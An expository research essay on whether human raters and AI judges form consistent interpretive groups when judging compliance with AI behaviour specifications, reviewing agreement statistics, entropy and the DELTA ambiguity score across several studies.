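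### Does a coherent group need support in the text?

*A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, a 2018 paper by researchers at Google, offers a way to judge labels without counting votes. It defines acceptable variation as the range of labels that meet a task's quality standard. In one example, a sentence links riboflavin deficiency to "dietary intake" of riboflavin, and 15 workers chose how riboflavin and the deficiency were related. One chose "prevents", which the paper accepts because the recommended intake does prevent the deficiency. Three chose "causes", which may be outside the acceptable range, since the deficiency comes from a lack of riboflavin.

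A majority can also be wrong. Six of ten workers described a recording of an electric kitchen beater as a drill. Two wrote "machine", which the paper accepts because it is true, though vaguer. One acceptable label can also be broader than another. For a sentence about fungi and fungal infections, the paper accepts both "causes", which 13 workers chose, and the broader "associated with", which one chose.

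In the paper, a label's quality depends on what the person requesting it needs. The researchers had so far identified acceptable labels by hand, in a fairly small part of their data. Someone still has to decide whether an unusual label fits the task.

One response is to treat any coherent group of attentive raters as having a valid reading. The experts who decide what a text supports are readers too, and in Kairam and Heer's data the experts' labels matched no single group of workers. A developer also has to deal with how careful people apply a rule, whatever its drafters intended.

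The best reply is that a group can apply a rule consistently and still be wrong. The raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot followed a consistent rule, but it was not the rule in their instructions. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Common Law Annotations* that high agreement does not ensure that labels are valid.

One reason to require textual support is that, when raters are supposed to apply a written rule, labels with no basis in its wording are poor evidence that the wording is ambiguous. The requirement also helps a developer decide whether to train the raters or rewrite the clause.

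But deciding whether the text supports a reading takes judgment, and drafters are most likely to reject a reading they never considered. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate. Their example is a rule that an AI system should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying it would require choosing whose understanding of those values should count.

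Requiring textual support is still the better test of whether a provision is ambiguous, because without it any shared mistake would count as a reading. The people who assess the text should not know how many raters hold each reading, so that they don't simply side with the majority. A group whose reading lacks textual support can still point to a practical problem. If half of all attentive raters judge the wrong message, the instructions need to be more prominent, even if they are clear.

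Written rationales could show which word or fact a group relies on, although Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. Having raters label the same items again could show whether a rater keeps to one reading or moves between two. Rewording the rule could test whether its wording causes the split. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) sets out to do something similar by giving raters different definitions of bias for the same articles and comparing the effect of the definitions with that of the raters' politics.

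## Do groups of readers appear when people and AI models judge compliance with rules for AI behaviour?

No published study appears to have clustered human raters, or a large panel of AI models, by how they read a specification for AI behaviour. Oesterling and colleagues came close when they inferred a separate rule for each rater from safety labels. Other researchers have shown that readers of such rules often disagree, sometimes about what the rules mean. But they have mostly measured how much readers disagree, and finding groups requires knowing who disagrees with whom.

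### Three AI judges and one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated several hundred thousand requests in which a model must trade one value off against another. They then had three AI models check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model specification, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The judges were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which had also written some of the answers. Each judge received the whole specification with a request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

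Over 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. From the flag rates and the agreement rates, we can work out how each pair disagreed:

| Pair | Agreed | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

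(This calculation counts "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" as one label. The published rates seem to do the same, because on that assumption they give a kappa of 0.42.)

Claude was the strictest judge, but differences in strictness can't explain all the disagreement. On 9.9% of the answers, o3 found a problem and Claude did not. Zhang and colleagues also note that no judge was consistently strict or lenient across contexts.

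In one of their disputed examples, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude flagged it because deliberately leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. So a demand for accuracy could be read as forbidding only false statements, or as forbidding misleading omissions too. Raters with these different readings would also give different labels to a product summary that lists only the advantages.

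Another user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm. The model replied that it had no access to a real one and explained a simplified example. Claude accepted this as educational, but o3 flagged it as financial advice given without a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult a qualified adviser. Like the dispute over "specific medical advice", this one depends on what counts as advice.

In a third case, a user asked the model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a provision that lets the model push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude flagged it under another provision that allows the model to transform text the user supplies. The judges may have understood both provisions the same way and disagreed about which should take priority.

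Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight or error. The judges' written reasoning supports this for the published examples. But a judge that requires a disclaimer in one answer may not require it in the next, and checking whether it is consistent takes many answers about finance.

Two schools need at least four judges, because a group of one has no internal agreement to measure. Three judges could not form two schools even with many more answers. With two labels, three judges either all agree or split two against one. These three split on 41.6% of the answers, with Claude alone on 18.5%, o3 on 14.0% and Gemini on 9.1%. An algorithm set to find two groups would put o3 and Gemini together and leave Claude alone, but that division matches fewer than half of the splits.

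### How often does a model disagree with itself?

Like human raters, AI models can contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They studied "constitutions", by which they mean lists of principles that a model infers from people's choices between two responses. Six models judged, for each principle and each pair of responses, whether the principle applied and, if so, which response it favoured.

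When two models both judged that a principle applied, they chose the same response about 72% of the time. When one model judged the same pairs of responses again, it repeated its earlier choice 80.5% of the time.

Two models that read every principle the same way and were equally inconsistent would also agree about 80.5% of the time. So nearly 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models would arise between two runs of a single model. That leaves only about 8 points for lasting differences, including differences in reading. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret the principles, though by their figures that portion is around 30%.

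We can't subtract the same amount from the disagreement among Zhang and colleagues' judges, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from checking one response against a specification. But the judges' agreement rates also reflect each judge's inconsistency with itself, which could explain some of the answers that o3 flagged and Claude passed.

Clifford and colleagues also report that two "executors" of one constitution, or methods for turning its list of principles into a single choice, agreed only 73% of the time. One executor was an AI judge that read the whole constitution and compared the two responses. The other was a majority vote, which counted how many principles favoured each response. The 73% figure shows that a list of principles leaves open what to do when they conflict. It doesn't measure agreement between two readers, because the majority vote doesn't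 interpret anything. Agreement rose to 78% after the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote others.

The Holocaust dispute may be of this kind. If several raters always put the user's interests first and several others always put the user's instructions first, they will form stable groups. Adding a sentence on which provision takes priority might get them to agree, but rewording either provision would not.

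### Judges from the same developer

A larger panel would also need judges from many developers. Models from one developer may agree because they learned from similar data and feedback, or because the developer used one to help train another. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is when models judge compliance.

Some indirect evidence suggests that AI models may group by developer when they judge compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same developer often favoured the same values in requests where the specification gave ambiguous guidance. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. However, these patterns appeared in the models' own answers, and a model may judge other models' answers differently.

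Shared training also doesn't guarantee agreement. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 26,000 requests on which five OpenAI models gave markedly different answers, although OpenAI had trained all five to follow the same specification. In Clifford and colleagues' study, four of the six models came from OpenAI. The refined principles made the six models agree less often about whether a principle applied, largely because of one of those four, GPT-5.4-nano. Clifford and colleagues describe it as the weakest of the six, so differences in ability may matter as well as differences in training.

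Suppose four Claude models and four GPT models judged whether "factual accuracy" forbids omissions, and their answers split by developer. The split would show that both readings are in use, but the eight models would be closer to two readers than eight as evidence about the wording.

The main limit on studies with AI judges is that it is harder to find independent readers than to collect enough labels. A researcher can easily have a model label every item several times, so missing labels and random inconsistency are both manageable.

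### A panel of five and twelve assigned readings

He and colleagues used five judges: two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules, and the judges decided whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement over a response by its entropy:

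entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of judges who chose each label. Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for three to two.

On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges split on more than half of the responses. This much disagreement can arise even when judges read a rule the same way, because a single dissent counts as a split. Five judges who share a reading but each independently mislabel 13% of responses would be unanimous only about half the time. Independent errors are a less plausible explanation for two of the rules. One requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The judges split on more than 85% of the responses for each, which independent errors would explain only if every judge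 got about a third of the labels wrong.

He and colleagues also simulated different readers by writing twelve interpretive strategies based on legal principles for reading statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly, and telling one of the Qwen models to use each in turn. Because the researchers assigned these readings, the simulation can show that judgements of compliance with a rule depend on how someone reads it, but not that readers divide along those lines on their own.

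The equality rule was among the most divisive for the five judges, yet the twelve strategies hardly changed how the Qwen model applied it, with an average entropy of at most 0.029. This suggests that the judges' disagreement did not come from reading the rule narrowly or broadly. They may have disagreed about how to judge responses to which the rule was not relevant. For example, a response that fixes a spreadsheet formula neither recognises a right to equality nor acts against it, but the judges had to answer yes or no.

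The successful rewordings fit this explanation. He et al. had another model revise five rules to reduce disagreement among the twelve simulated readers. The model changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty into a ban on promoting or condoning them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Two of the other four revisions also turned a duty into a ban. A response about spreadsheets plainly complies with such a ban. Part of the fall may therefore come from making the rule easier to satisfy, since a rule that nothing violates has zero entropy.

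A rule can have low entropy on everyday conversations without being clear, because those conversations may include few contested items. A rule against medical advice was among the five most stable, with an entropy of at most 0.043, but few ordinary requests are about medicine.

To find out how each of the five judges reads a rule by default, He and colleagues took the responses that the model labelled differently when told to read the rule narrowly and when told to read it broadly. They then checked which of the two labels matched the one it gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, to varying degrees, though most of them read a few rules narrowly. This is some evidence against a split into a narrow camp and a broad one, at least among these five models.

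Giving all five judges the same strategy tests more directly whether their readings differ. If they disagreed only because they read a rule differently, and if they followed the instruction perfectly, they would all agree once they shared a strategy. On the five rules that divided the judges most, a shared strategy usually lowered the entropy but didn't eliminate it, and for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few strategies helped. The remaining disagreement could come from errors or from models applying the same strategy differently.

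### Why the same score can hide two schools

Entropy is calculated only from the number of judges on each side, so it can't show whether the same judges repeatedly agree with each other. The same is true of DELTA, a score that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes for how ambiguous a rule or policy is in use.

To calculate it, they ask each rater two questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" gets a value x of 1, and one who gives the opposite answers gets 0. A rater who answers yes to both or no to both gets 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

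d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

For each case, d is 0 when every rater firmly gives the same verdict and 1 when the average is 0.5. The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

Dong and colleagues split d into two parts:

d = 4 × (average of x(1 − x) over the raters) + 4 × (variance of x between raters).

The first term measures indecision within raters, and the second measures disagreement between them. Suppose two of four raters say that a policy permits a case, and the other two say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits it. Their ratings are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so x̄ is 0.75 and d is 0.75. The two undecided raters contribute 0.5 of d, and the difference between the pairs contributes 0.25.

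The split is useful because a policy can score 1 for different reasons. The whole score comes from the within-rater part if all four raters are undecided, and from the between-rater part if two firmly say "permitted" and two firmly say "prohibited". The within-rater part can also contain carelessness, because someone who tosses a coin for each question gives matching answers only half the time and so looks undecided on half the cases.

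A high between-rater part still doesn't show that there are schools. Here are two invented panels of four raters, who judge six cases and always give firm answers:

| Case | Raters who say "permitted" in panel 1 | Raters who say "permitted" in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

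Every case splits both panels in half, so d is 1 for each case and both panels have a DELTA score of 1, all of it from differences between raters. Every rater in both panels says "permitted" three times, so no rater is stricter than another.

In panel 1, raters 1 and 2 agree on all six cases, as do raters 3 and 4, and raters from different pairs never agree. This is the pattern we would expect from two schools. In panel 2, every pair of raters agrees on exactly two cases, so there are no groups.

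Both panels also have the same entropy and the same Fleiss' kappa, −0.33. Schools can be detected only from the full label matrix, so the 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report would not show whether there were any, even if it came from fifty judges.

### Human and simulated raters

Dong and colleagues collected such a matrix from people, but for university speech policies rather than rules about AI. They wrote 20 policies, ranging from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Each policy had 30 raters from the United States, split equally among Republicans, independents and Democrats. Every rater applied two policies to the same 20 real incidents. The researchers asked raters to set aside their own views and apply the policy as written, like a referee. They replaced the 7% of respondents who failed an attention check.

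Each policy therefore has an almost ideal matrix, in which all 30 raters judged the same 20 cases. Dong and colleagues used these labels to calculate DELTA scores, not to group the raters. But they have released their data, so other researchers could look for groups and check whether those groups follow party lines, which would suggest a difference in values. The researchers should compare whole groups, since the agreement rate of a single pair of raters has a standard error of about 0.11. The data can't show much about whether groups persist across provisions, since each rater saw only two policies.

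The researchers also simulated raters with AI models. One model wrote descriptions of 30 people with a stake in the topic, and another answered as each of them. Across the 20 policies, the simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones (1 would mean the same order), which Dong and colleagues call moderate. With only 20 policies, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.76. Asking AI models to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did worse.

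Simulated raters are less suitable for finding schools. The model wrote their descriptions in pairs with opposing interests, as prompted, so a clustering algorithm might only recover that opposition. The simulated raters also answered "from their own point of view", while the human raters were supposed to ignore theirs. Some of the simulated raters' disagreement may therefore be about values, even where the human raters disagree about wording.

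In another test, Dong and colleagues deliberately created two interpretive groups. They based the scenario on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic and wrote 20 policies. Ten sounded vague but used ideas that both groups would apply the same way. The other ten sounded precise but depended on a term that the groups understood differently. DELTA correctly ranked the vague-sounding policies as the ten least ambiguous. AI models that rated the texts directly put the policies in nearly the reverse order.

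The result is a good reason to test rules on concrete cases, since readers can still disagree about a rule that sounds precise. It doesn't show that such groups occur naturally, because the researchers wrote each group's reading into the descriptions of the raters. They suggest a procedure for real respondents but do not carry it out. It involves choosing a few cases that reveal how someone reads the key terms, grouping people by their answers, and checking whether the same groups appear on other cases.

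### Groups that disagree about which rules to adopt

Researchers have grouped people by their votes on which rules an AI model should follow, but not by their judgements of whether a model complied with those rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which He and colleagues describe. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals through Pol.is, an online platform for large discussions. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The resulting "public constitution" contained statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups the exercise identified.

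Pol.is finds opinion groups from a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, much like a label matrix. As Dong and colleagues explain, members of a group vote like each other and differently from other groups. But a vote records whether someone wants the rule, not which responses they think would break it. Two people can both vote for "The AI should not give specific medical advice" when one means advice tailored to a patient and the other means any dosage, which would put them in the same opinion group but different interpretive schools. People who vote on opposite sides may also understand the rule the same way.

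People could therefore agree on a rule while reading it differently, and some political theories expect vague wording to win broader support for this reason. Dong and colleagues tested this idea on four Pol.is conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They compared each statement's ambiguity, measured by its DELTA score, with its support in whichever of two opinion groups liked it less. If vagueness broadened support, more ambiguous statements should have had more support in that group. None of the four conversations showed a stable relationship of this kind, and in the one about energy, ambiguous statements tended to have slightly less support. The DELTA scores in this test came from simulated raters, and Dong and colleagues did not check them against human judgments of the same statements.
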